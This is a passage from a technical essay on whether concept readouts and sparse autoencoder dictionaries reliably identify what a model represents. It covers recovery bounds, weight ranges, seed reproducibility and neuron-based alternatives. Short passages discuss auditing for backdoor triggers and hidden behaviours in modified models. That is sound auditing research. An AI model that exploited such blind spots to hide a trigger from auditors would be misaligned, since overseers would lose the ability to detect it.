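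Other versions of the theorem have the same problem. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten, 2010) extends the guarantee to every k below half the spark. It replaces the square root with the length of the shortest vector that 2k atoms can produce from weights of total length one. A single pair of atoms with a similarity of 0.69 keeps that length below 0.56, so the bound stays above 2. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2005) bounds the error of the convex method at about 8.8ε when the restricted isometry constant at order 4k is 0.2, which gives 5.3 for a residual of 0.6. The paper also explains that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, because even someone who knew the true support would absorb into the weights any noise that pointed along the true atoms.

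These are worst cases, and Donoho and colleagues describe their own conditions as unduly restrictive. In their 30,000 simulated trials with codes of one to three atoms, the convex method recovered the support almost perfectly, with errors far below the bound. But those trials used random noise, which rarely resembles an atom.

The residuals of concept readouts may not be harmless. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the residuals of sparse autoencoders from the activations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models. A linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the residual vector, and a linear probe predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. They infer that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Both the predictable and the unpredictable part of the residual also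 damaged the language model's predictions in proportion to their size. This evidence concerns learned dictionaries for language models, but a fixed word list is, if anything, more likely to miss whole directions.

Accurate weights would not guarantee an accurate list either, since a code can be close to the true one and still include many small false weights. Donoho and colleagues criticise fitting sparse models and then treating the fitted terms as "dependable features". They prove that the convex method selects only true atoms if the auditor overstates the noise by enough. A residual of 0.6 leaves little room for this, because overstating it by two thirds gives a tolerance of 1, which even the empty code fits within.

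A more promising approach tests the readout after the solver has produced it. Gribonval, Figueras i Ventura and Vandergheynst (2005), in *A Simple Test to Check the Optimality of Sparse Signal Approximations*, use the residual's inner products with the atoms instead of its length. A readout of k concepts passes if

(largest inner product) + √(sum of the squares of the 2k largest) < ½σ² × (smallest weight)

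Here σ is the shortest length that appears in Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten's bound. If the readout passes, every code that is at least as sparse and fits at least as well has the same support. A readout with a large residual can pass if the residual is spread thinly over many atoms. But a ten-concept Lasso readout at λ = 0.2 never passes, because each reported atom has an inner product of 0.2 with the residual. The left side is then at least 0.83, so the smallest weight would have to exceed 1.66 to pass. Refitting the weights by least squares makes those ten inner products zero, so an auditor should refit before testing.

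Large residuals are more dangerous when the dictionary is also learned. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, guarantee recovery only when the error is below a threshold that depends on the dictionary, and they show why some threshold is necessary. If each data point is one of several perpendicular atoms, an error tolerance of 0.71 allows a dictionary to replace two of those atoms with their midpoint, which merges two concepts into one.

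### Swapping one name for another

If "sofa" and "couch" have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and a readout gives "sofa" a weight of 0.2, the closest substitute is a weight of 0.18 on "couch". This substitution changes the reconstruction by 0.2 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.087.

A readout with a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the embedding leaves a residual of 0.600. If swapping the words adds an error of 0.087 at right angles to that residual, the squares of the two add, so the new residual is √(0.600² + 0.087²) = 0.606 and the similarity falls only to about 0.795. The fit therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either word. In an exact readout, the same swap would be obvious because the residual would rise from zero to 0.087.

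The wrong name can even fit better than the right one. This happens if the change in the reconstruction points slightly towards the residual, with a cosine similarity above 0.073. If the residual points in a random direction in 512 dimensions, each wrong name has about a one in 20 chance of fitting better, so a word with many near-synonyms is more likely to have at least one that does.

Swapping several concepts at once is still hard to detect. For example, ten perpendicular concepts with weights of 0.25 give a similarity of about 0.80. Replacing each concept with a neighbour whose similarity to it is 0.9 lowers the total only to 0.72 if the ten errors are also perpendicular, even though the two lists have no word in common.

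Centring makes SpLiCE less vulnerable because it lowers the similarity of a pair of atoms at the pruning limit from 0.9 to about 0.69. Moving a weight of 0.2 from one of these atoms to the other then lowers the reconstruction's similarity to the embedding from 0.80 to 0.787, which is still a small difference on which to base a finding.

### The smallest and largest weight a concept can have

When data are consistent with more than one answer, economists can use partial identification, a research programme that Charles Manski began in 1989, and report every value consistent with the data and their stated assumptions. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, explains that the analysis starts with as few assumptions as possible, then adds more and reports how each one changes the set of values, which may narrow to a single value although that is not the goal.

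For a concept readout, the auditor chooses a tolerance τ and solves two problems for each concept i:

minimise wᵢ, then maximise wᵢ, subject to ‖z − Cw‖ ≤ τ and w ≥ 0

Both problems are convex, because the average of two codes that meet the tolerance also meets it, and the quantity to optimise is linear. If the smallest weight is above zero, every code that fits uses the concept, but if it is zero, at least one leaves it out.

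The method is older than sparse coding. Batlle, Patil and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization-based frequentist confidence intervals for functionals in constrained inverse problems*, trace it to Burrus's 1965 work on gamma-ray and neutron spectra. Physicists had too few independent measurements to determine the spectrum, but they could still compute finite ranges because a spectrum cannot be negative. Interpretability researchers have applied similar reasoning to whole models. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines the set of all models whose expected loss is within ε of a reference model's, and studies how much a variable's importance differs among them.

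For woman, beach and swimwear, with z = (0.707, 0.707, 0), the ranges are:

| Tolerance τ | Cosine similarity at least | Woman | Beach | Swimwear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.44 to 0.81 | 0.44 to 0.81 | 0 to 0.36 |
| 0.20 | 0.980 | 0.17 to 0.91 | 0.17 to 0.91 | 0 to 0.73 |
| 0.28 | 0.960 | 0 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.99 | 0 to 1.02 |

The largest possible weight for swimwear is τ/0.274. Lower weights for woman and beach can offset swimwear in the first two coordinates, but nothing cancels its third coordinate, so 0.274 times its weight cannot exceed the tolerance τ. This formula holds until the weights for woman and beach reach zero, just above τ = 0.28.

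At τ = 0.1, an auditor can report that every fitting code contains woman and beach, and that swimwear might be present. At τ = 0.28, no single concept is necessary, and any of the three could be the largest. The Lasso at λ = 0.2 returns only swimwear for this embedding, with no sign that the other two were possible.

### What each added assumption changes

With thousands of atoms, a tolerance alone barely constrains the weights. Other words can usually replace any one word, so the smallest allowed weight is zero for most concepts. Centring also removes the upper limit on every weight, because a positive combination of SpLiCE's centred atoms equals zero.

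A limit on total weight restricts the codes and, unlike a limit on the number of concepts, keeps the problem convex. The dictionary of woman, beach and holiday shows what the limit does when the fit must be exact:

| Assumptions | Woman | Beach | Holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit only | any | any | any |
| No negative weights | 0.18 to 0.71 | 0 to 0.71 | 0 to 0.88 |
| Total weight at most 1.2 as well | 0.18 to 0.39 | 0 to 0.28 | 0.54 to 0.88 |

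Under the last set of assumptions, holiday appears in every code. But if the network built this embedding from woman and beach, the true total is 1.41, so the limit excludes the true code and the narrow range for holiday is wrong. The assumptions in the second row allow the true code and still establish that woman is present. An auditor who reports only the last row hides that the finding about holiday depends on the limit on the total.

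### Sums that stay fixed

Some combinations of weights are the same in every exact code, even when the individual weights are not. Take a weighted sum h₁w₁ + … + hₘwₘ, and allow negative weights. The sum has only one possible value exactly when there is some vector u such that

hᵢ = ⟨aᵢ, u⟩ for every atom aᵢ

If such a u exists, the sum equals ⟨Cw, u⟩, which is ⟨z, u⟩ for every code. If no such u exists, some change to the weights alters the sum without changing Cw, and scaling that change can give the sum any value.

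In the holiday dictionary, taking the inner product with u = (1, 0, 0) shows that the weight on woman plus 0.6 times the weight on holiday is always 0.707. Using u = (0, 1, 0) shows the same for the weight on beach plus 0.8 times the weight on holiday. The plain total of the three weights is not fixed, because that would require a u whose inner product with every atom is 1, and any u that gives 1 for woman and beach gives 1.4 for holiday. An individual weight is fixed only if its atom is not a linear combination of the others.

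A fixed sum equals ⟨z, u⟩, so an auditor could compute it from the embedding without solving for a code. The dictionary adds information about which words share that amount.

With a tolerance of τ, the sum of the weights, each multiplied by its atom's inner product with u, lies within τ‖u‖ of ⟨z, u⟩. Banning negative weights also gives one-sided limits. If u has an inner product of 1 with "woman" and at most zero with every other atom, then the weight of "woman" is at least ⟨z, u⟩ − τ‖u‖. For the three-atom dictionary, u = (1, 0, −2.48) gives a minimum weight of 0.707 − 2.68τ, which reaches zero at τ = 0.264. Anyone can check this bound with a few multiplications. A large vocabulary is unlikely to have such a direction for "woman" alone, because "lady" and "girl" point in much the same direction, but it might have one for all three words together.

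### Groups of similar words

The total weight of a group of synonyms can be determined much more precisely than the weight of each word. Suppose that "sofa" and "couch" have a similarity of 0.9 and are at right angles to all the other concepts in a code. The best fit gives each a weight of 0.3 and reaches a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the embedding. If we accept codes with a cosine similarity as low as 0.794, each word can have any weight from 0.07 to 0.53, but the total stays between 0.50 and 0.70. If we lower the threshold to 0.789, either word can have a weight of zero, but the total is still at least 0.47.

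The total weight on sofa and couch is stable because moving weight from one to the other barely changes the reconstruction, while adding weight to both changes it a lot. If the tolerance allows an additional error of length s at right angles to the best fit's residual, each weight can change by up to 2.29s in either direction, their total by up to 1.03s and the difference between them by up to 4.47s. For four phrases that all have similarities of 0.9 with one another, the total can change by only 1.04s.

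Tsao (2018), in *Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable*, proved the corresponding result for regression and illustrated it with a classic dataset on the heat that cement gives off. Its four ingredients form two strongly correlated pairs. In one pair, the individual effects were 27.5 and 8.4, with standard errors of 36.8 and 38.8, so the data hardly constrained either. Their average was 17.9, with a standard error of only 1.6. (Tsao first reversed the sign of one ingredient in each pair so that the two correlated positively.)

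The result requires the group to be at most weakly correlated with everything outside it. Woman and beach fail this requirement because both overlap with swimwear. At τ = 0.1, their total weight ranges from 0.90 to 1.56, so relative to its size it is nearly as uncertain as either weight alone. Adding swimwear to the group narrows the range to between 1.22 and 1.56, but an auditor who wants to know about swimwear cannot use that total. Clusters of synonyms should therefore be broad enough to include the likely substitutes and narrow enough that the auditor can still answer their question from the total.

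*Group-bound* (Meinshausen, 2013) uses linear programming to compute a lower limit on a group's total weight. The method can detect a group even when it cannot detect any single member, and adding a duplicate word to a detected group does not weaken the result. The limits hold for all groups at once, so an auditor can test many clusters without a further correction. But the guarantee assumes that the true code has the smallest total weight of all codes that reproduce the noise-free signal. In the holiday example, the true code under this assumption is woman and holiday rather than woman and beach.

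### Choosing the tolerance

If the noise has a known distribution, the auditor can set the tolerance τ so that the noise is shorter than τ in 95% of cases. In those cases, the true code meets the tolerance, and every concept's range contains its true value. These ranges tend to be wide. Burrus proposed a tighter rule for one quantity at a time, which sets τ² to the smallest achievable squared error plus a small allowance. In one particle-physics application, this rule roughly halved the width of the ranges.

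For decades, it was an open question whether the tighter rule covers the truth as often as intended. Rust and O'Leary published a supposed proof in 1994, and a later paper offered a counterexample. Batlle and colleagues showed that this counterexample was invalid, then found a valid one, so the rule can miss the truth too often. *Simultaneous Frequentist Calibration of Confidence Regions for Multiple Functionals* (2025) locates the mistake in the 1994 proof, which relied on a property that holds for any vector u fixed in advance, although the u chosen by the optimisation depends on the data.

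Neither rule transfers easily to concept readouts. An embedding has no measurement noise with a known distribution, and the residual may contain concepts missing from the dictionary. The smallest achievable error doesn't help either, because nonnegative weights on thousands of centred atoms can probably reproduce the embedding exactly.

In practice, τ must be at least as large as the readout's own residual, because a smaller tolerance would exclude the code that the auditor is reporting. Even this minimum may be too strict. Bhalla and colleagues found a similarity of 0.76 for combined pictures in their additivity test, which corresponds to a residual of 0.65. If ordinary scenes are no more additive than those pictures, a tolerance below 0.65 could exclude the correct concepts.

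An auditor can report the tolerance at which each finding fails instead of choosing a single tolerance. In the three-atom example, woman stops being necessary at τ = 0.264, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.964. A readout with a cosine similarity of only 0.80 has a residual more than twice that tolerance, so it does not support the claim that woman must be present.

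## Whether a learned dictionary comes out the same twice

So far the dictionary has been fixed, and only the weights on its atoms were uncertain. For the inner layers of a language model, an auditor usually has to learn the dictionary as well by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's activations. Training again from a different random seed gives a different dictionary. In the two main comparisons, between 25% and 70% of the atoms from one run had no close counterpart in another.

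### How an SAE learns and names its atoms

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation z into a code w, and a decoder, which turns the code into a reconstruction ẑ:

w = σ(Ez + b)

ẑ = Cw + c

The columns of C are the atoms, and b and c are constant vectors. Each row of E determines when one atom becomes active. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in the popular TopK design it also zeroes all but the k largest. Training starts from random values of E and C and adjusts both over millions or billions of activations to reduce the squared length of the residual. Designs without a fixed k usually add a penalty for long codes.

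This process doesn't assign meanings to atoms, so a language model usually describes each atom afterwards, based on passages on which it was active. A language model then uses the description to predict whether the atom will be active on new passages, and its accuracy is the description's score.

Learning the dictionary adds a second ambiguity to the choice of weights. For any invertible matrix M,

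Cw = (CM)(M⁻¹w)

so the dictionary CM, with codes M⁻¹w, reproduces every activation exactly as well as C does. Sparsity rules out most choices of M, because M⁻¹w usually has few zeros. If M only reorders or rescales the atoms, the codes stay just as sparse and the concepts stay the same. The trouble comes from any other M that leaves the codes about as sparse as before.

### What the uniqueness theorems require

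In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), Hillar and Sommer prove that a learned dictionary can be unique. They assume that every activation is an exact weighted sum of at most k atoms from a dictionary of m, and that no two different codes using at most k atoms each give the same activation. The second assumption holds when the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, is above 2k. Given enough varied activations, any other dictionary of m atoms that reproduces them all with at most k atoms each must contain the same atoms, up to order and scale.

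The case k = 2 shows how the proof works. All activations built from woman and beach lie in one plane. A rival dictionary has a limited number of atom pairs, so if there are enough of these activations, at least two that point in different directions must use the same rival pair. Those two activations determine the plane, so the rival pair spans it too. The same argument applies to the plane of woman and dog, which meets the plane of woman and beach only along the line of woman. Hillar and Sommer apply this argument to every pair to show that the rival dictionary must have an atom along the line of each original atom.

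Their construction uses k(m choose k)² activations, where (m choose k) is the number of ways to pick k atoms from m. Garfinkle and Hillar lowered this number and extended the result to noisy data, with errors in the atoms proportional to the noise as long as the noise is small enough. Their count is

N = m(k − 1)(m choose k) + m

| Atoms (m) | Active atoms (k) | Activations that suffice |
|---|---|---|
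| 10 | 2 | 460 |
| 100 | 3 | 32 million |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 4,096 | 40 | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |

The theorem shows that a unique dictionary is possible in principle, but a long SAE training run uses about 10¹⁰ activations, too few for the theorem to guarantee uniqueness at realistic dictionary sizes. Dictionaries of that size could still be unique, because N activations are sufficient but far fewer might be enough.

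Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires only m different supports in the data, but the supports that contain a given atom must have no other atom in common. If "woman" never occurred without "beach", other pairs of directions in their plane could replace both atoms, and more data of the same kind would not help. This condition matters for audits because suspicious associations involve concepts that tend to occur together, which are the hardest to separate.

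In principle, checking a learned dictionary and its codes against the theorem's assumptions could confirm that they are unique up to the noise, but Garfinkle and Hillar know of no efficient way to do this in general. The theorem also applies only to dictionaries that fit every activation within the noise, and SAE training may not find one. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the training objective, which is not convex and has many local optima.

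### How researchers match atoms across runs

The order of the atoms in an SAE is arbitrary, so researchers match atoms from different runs by cosine similarity. The simplest rule matches each atom to the most similar atom in the other run, so several atoms can have the same match. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity.

Both studies described next count a pair of atoms as a match only if their similarity is at least 0.7. Such a pair would almost never arise by chance. Among 131,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to a given atom would have a similarity of only about 0.07. But matched atoms can still be up to 46 degrees apart. In the swimwear example, two versions of an atom with a similarity of 0.996 gave readouts with no concept in common, so a match at 0.7 is weak evidence that two runs would give an auditor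 the same answer.

Paulo and Belrose use a strict version of the test. They count an atom as shared only if its decoder vector and its encoder vector both match it to the same atom in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Shared atoms therefore point in similar directions and respond to similar activations. By this test, two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their atoms, compared with 30% for Llama 3 8B. The two Pythia SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting values.

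Training more SAEs recovers more of the missing atoms, but slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in an average run still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched atoms have convincing names. The name "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" scored 0.865, well above the average of 0.72. That atom's closest partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows that an atom's name can score highly even when another run doesn't find the same atom.

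In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 activations and counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match for each atom. On average, an atom had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but few atoms were near that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

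### Why one study finds 30% and another 75%

The average of 0.75 is also the share of atoms that we would expect to find in any one other run, so it is comparable with the results from Paulo and Belrose:

| Model | Atoms in each SAE | Vectors that must match | Share found in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
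| GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder only | about 75% |

Dictionary size probably explains part of the gap, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries on the same model overlap less. The GPT-2 test is also easier to pass because it leaves out the encoder. Both teams got nearly the same matches with one-to-one pairing as with nearest neighbours, so that choice seems to matter little.

The models and the places where the researchers took the activations also differ. Training time works in the opposite direction, because longer training increases the overlap and the Pythia SAEs trained on eight billion tokens, compared with one billion for the GPT-2 SAEs. Neither study separates all these effects, so an auditor can't use either figure to predict the overlap for a new model. The only reliable way to find out is to train a second SAE on that model and measure the overlap.

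The design of the SAE also makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, with about the same number of active atoms:

| Design | Active atoms | Variance explained | Reappear in at most 5% of runs | Reappear in at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total weight | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
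| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several code lengths, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each atom. In this comparison, the designs that fit better are less repeatable. The most repeatable design leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. A larger residual lets more codes fit about equally well, so an auditor who chooses that design may reduce ambiguity in the dictionary but add some back in the weights.

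### What the unstable atoms do

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable atoms matter by setting them to zero. Unstable atoms are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable atoms for every stable one. Removing the unstable atoms barely changed the reconstruction and only modestly affected GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. Removing a quarter as many stable atoms did much more damage.

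Stable and unstable atoms also have different descriptions. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable atoms and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% for unstable atoms and 32.0% for stable ones. Unstable atoms tend to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. GPT-5 predicted whether an atom was stable from its description alone with an accuracy of 0.88. Descriptions could therefore give an auditor with a single SAE an easy first warning of instability, at least for models similar to GPT-2.

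This is reassuring for an auditor who studies a model's everyday behaviour, but less so for one looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A trigger can be a rare string of characters, and unstable atoms tend to respond to that kind of input. The trigger's effect would barely show in an average over ordinary text.

Unstable atoms rarely reappear individually, but they occupy much the same part of the space in every run, so they are not random directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions among one SAE's unstable atoms accounted for a second SAE's unstable atoms nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. But this shared region is so large that an auditor could hardly give it a useful name. Its effective number of dimensions is about 60% of the whole space's, compared with 80% for the stable atoms.

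Gerasimov and colleagues show how this can happen with an artificial example. They built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known atoms, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although the SAEs found the region they shared. Any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of this dictionary is at most 3, and Hillar and Sommer's theorem doesn't cover it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable atom in a real model.

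### How much more training data helps

Longer training makes dictionaries more repeatable, up to a point. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of atoms that almost never reappeared fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used the strict test from Paulo and Belrose. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of atoms that matched the reference was:

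| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved Gemma's predictions almost as well as the reference SAEs, scoring only 0.007 lower on average on a scale where 1 means no loss. Yet about 98% of their atoms still had no strict match in the reference, so an auditor who looked only at the prediction score would wrongly think training had finished. The scores for the atoms' descriptions did not rise consistently with more data, so they were no better as a guide.

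A weaker match can be very misleading. In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, an atom had the same partner by both encoder and decoder, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. The description in the small run was about medical topics, particularly cancer, while the one in the reference was about mathematical expressions, code and lists.

The study compares different amounts of data, not different seeds, so it doesn't show how well two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens from different seeds would agree. Their overlap may well be lower than these figures. In two of the paper's three printed examples, the matched atoms have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random values.

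Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually learn the same atoms as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that the two runs have the same objective, that the average loss on the data approaches its true value, and that training gets close to the best solution. It also assumes that the best solution is unique except for the order of its atoms. More data can reduce sampling error and help training, but it cannot make the solution unique if several dictionaries are equally good.

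### Concepts with no single correct set of atoms

Several dictionaries might be equally good if a concept lies along a curve or surface (a manifold), as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* argues.

Suppose a network represents the time of day as a circle in a plane. One SAE might learn atoms for midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., spaced 120 degrees apart. Every time of day is then a nonnegative sum of the two nearest atoms. Another SAE might learn 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m., which works equally well and uses codes of the same length. The closest atoms from the two runs have a similarity of 0.5, so all three would be unmatched at a cut-off of 0.7. For an activation at 10 a.m., one readout would list 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and the other 4 a.m. and noon.

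With more atoms, the test can miss the same disagreement. If each run had twelve atoms spaced two hours apart, and one set was an hour later than the other, every atom would have a match with a similarity of 0.97, even though the names of the matched atoms would refer to different hours.

The paper found such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for colours, temperatures, ages and days of the week. The model seems to use them, because moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed its output smoothly. Ideally, an SAE would use the same small group of atoms for every value on a curve. The five SAE designs in the study instead spread each shape over more atoms than its dimensions required, with each atom covering part of it. For calendar years, some atoms represented the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others represented the decade.

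This is good evidence that a single atom can be too small a unit for some concepts. It is less direct evidence about seeds, since the experiments compare designs and sparsity levels rather than repeated runs. The explanation also fits some of the unstable atoms in GPT-2 better than others. A day of the week or a colour has an obvious place on a circle, but many unstable atoms respond to fragments of words, which don't obviously form a continuous shape.

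SAEs show the same instability on the artificial example with 20 atoms in a plane, but for a different reason. That example has a correct set of atoms, which the SAEs failed to find, whereas a true circle has no correct set. An auditor who sees two runs disagree cannot tell from that alone which is the case.

In either case, the auditor could report a group of atoms. Grouping atoms that point in similar directions helps with synonyms but may not work for a curved concept, because atoms for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tested five ways to group the atoms for colours, days and temperatures. Cosine similarity failed to recover the groups, and measures of which atoms tend to be active together worked best. The test covered only three atoms for each concept, and the paper describes such grouping as a workaround.

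### Anchoring and pooling

One remedy is to constrain training. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for vision models, anchor the atoms to typical points computed from the data, according to Gerasimov and colleagues. This reduces the seed's influence, but the anchors depend on the dataset. An auditor using this method should repeat it on a different sample of data as well as with a different seed, because runs on the same sample could agree because they share anchors.

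Another remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the atoms that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the atoms from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained more repeatable atoms. A dictionary built from the least repeatable atoms was much worse. The method needed only a modest number of runs.

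Pooling seems the better choice for an auditor who can do the extra runs, because it gives each atom a reappearance rate that can go into the report. But it favours whatever is easy to learn. If every run learned "blue square" in place of separate atoms for blue and square, pooling would keep the wrong atom and give it a perfect reappearance rate. It could also discard an atom that represents a rare trigger. During the further training, some atoms moved towards less repeatable directions, which suggests that those directions carry information that the stable atoms leave out.

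### Using the network's own neurons

An auditor can also avoid learning a dictionary by using a language model's own neurons, the hidden units in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each neuron computes an activation hᵢ from its input and adds hᵢvᵢ to the residual stream, the running total that the layers read from and write to. The vector vᵢ is a fixed part of the network. The block's output is therefore a weighted sum, like a concept readout, but the network has already computed the weights. The auditor has no seed, sparsity penalty or solver to choose, so two auditors with the same network and input will get the same numbers.

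Researchers moved away from studying individual neurons because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not natural units for human understanding, and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that much of this evidence had been misread. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

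Other recent work supports part of this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE atoms. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), written at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates neurons and what neurons write to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

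However, a list of active neurons can be far too long to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the specialised blocks of one Qwen model. This raised its prediction loss by only 2.9% but still left 320 active neurons in each layer for every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous inneratom-ai applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons per token. The largest needed a smaller share, 21.5%, but about twenty times as many neurons. An auditor who wants a list of 20 concepts must therefore leave out most of the active neurons or group them, and either choice brings back some of the ambiguity.

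Neurons also cover only part of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects extra features to be packed into almost perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but not in MLP neurons. If that is right, an auditor who starts from a residual-stream activation still has to decompose it. An auditor also has to decompose a CLIP embedding, which is the output of the whole encoder rather than a list of neuron activations.

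Older evidence also counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand than neurons did. Cammarata attributes the messy layers of InceptionV1, another early image model, to architectural problems that later designs fixed. If AlexNet had similar problems, this result may not apply to current models, which is a good reason to test each kind of network separately.

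### A fixed vector still needs a name

Using neurons fixes the vectors and weights but not the labels. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards "John" on two unrelated prompts. One is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other asks who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron's automated description, which covers only what activates it, doesn't mention "John". An auditor relying on that description would miss what the two prompts have in common, and one relying on the neuron's output might miss what triggers it.

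The name can also depend on the texts the auditor uses. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. The number of functions a neuron has also depends partly on definitions. Cammarata's figure of 90% depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as "one thing". For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, which could be one broad concept or several.

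Tigges and colleagues test names by using them to make predictions. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is useful evidence that the descriptions are informative, but random text is an easy comparison. To tell whether a neuron responds to the Titanic or to ships in general, an auditor would need to test the description on passages about other ships.

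## Whether the same dictionary gives the same active concepts

An auditor reads codes, so a dictionary that is nearly the same across training runs is still of limited use if it gives different concepts for the same input. Nelson and colleagues measured atoms and codes separately in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. For standard TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched atoms from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.81, but the overlap between supports (the number of atoms in both divided by the number in either) was only 0.40. With 40 active atoms per run, the two supports share about 23.

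### One dictionary, two encoders

Different atoms explain some of this disagreement, but codes can differ even when the atoms are identical. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary that contains two perpendicular atoms and two mixtures of them. For example, the dictionary could contain "woman" (1, 0), "beach" (0, 1), "sunbather" (0.894, 0.447) and "seaside" (0.447, 0.894). The embedding (0.707, 0.707) can then be written exactly with two atoms in two ways, as 0.707 of woman plus 0.707 of beach or as 0.527 of sunbather plus 0.527 of seaside.

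The theorem extends this to whole encoders. For this dictionary and any continuous encoder that uses at most k atoms, a second continuous encoder produces the same reconstructions. If some reconstruction has a component in the plane of the four atoms, the two encoders activate different sets of atoms on at least one input. Their residuals are identical, so no measure of fit can distinguish them.

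The proof shows that stable atoms don't imply stable codes, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Its dictionary is extreme, since all the atoms lie in a space of only k dimensions. The proof also allows the second encoder to be any continuous function, whereas SAE training can produce only encoders of one simple form.

### Checking only the groups that occur

The classical restricted isometry property would rule out such dictionaries, but checking it means going through every group of 2k atoms. Nelson and colleagues replace it with an approximate version, aRIP, which covers only the groups that pairs of inputs can activate. Let S be the set of atoms active on at least one of two randomly drawn inputs. The dictionary satisfies aRIP at level δ if, for every S that the data can produce, the restricted isometry inequality holds with constant δ for all weights on the atoms in S.

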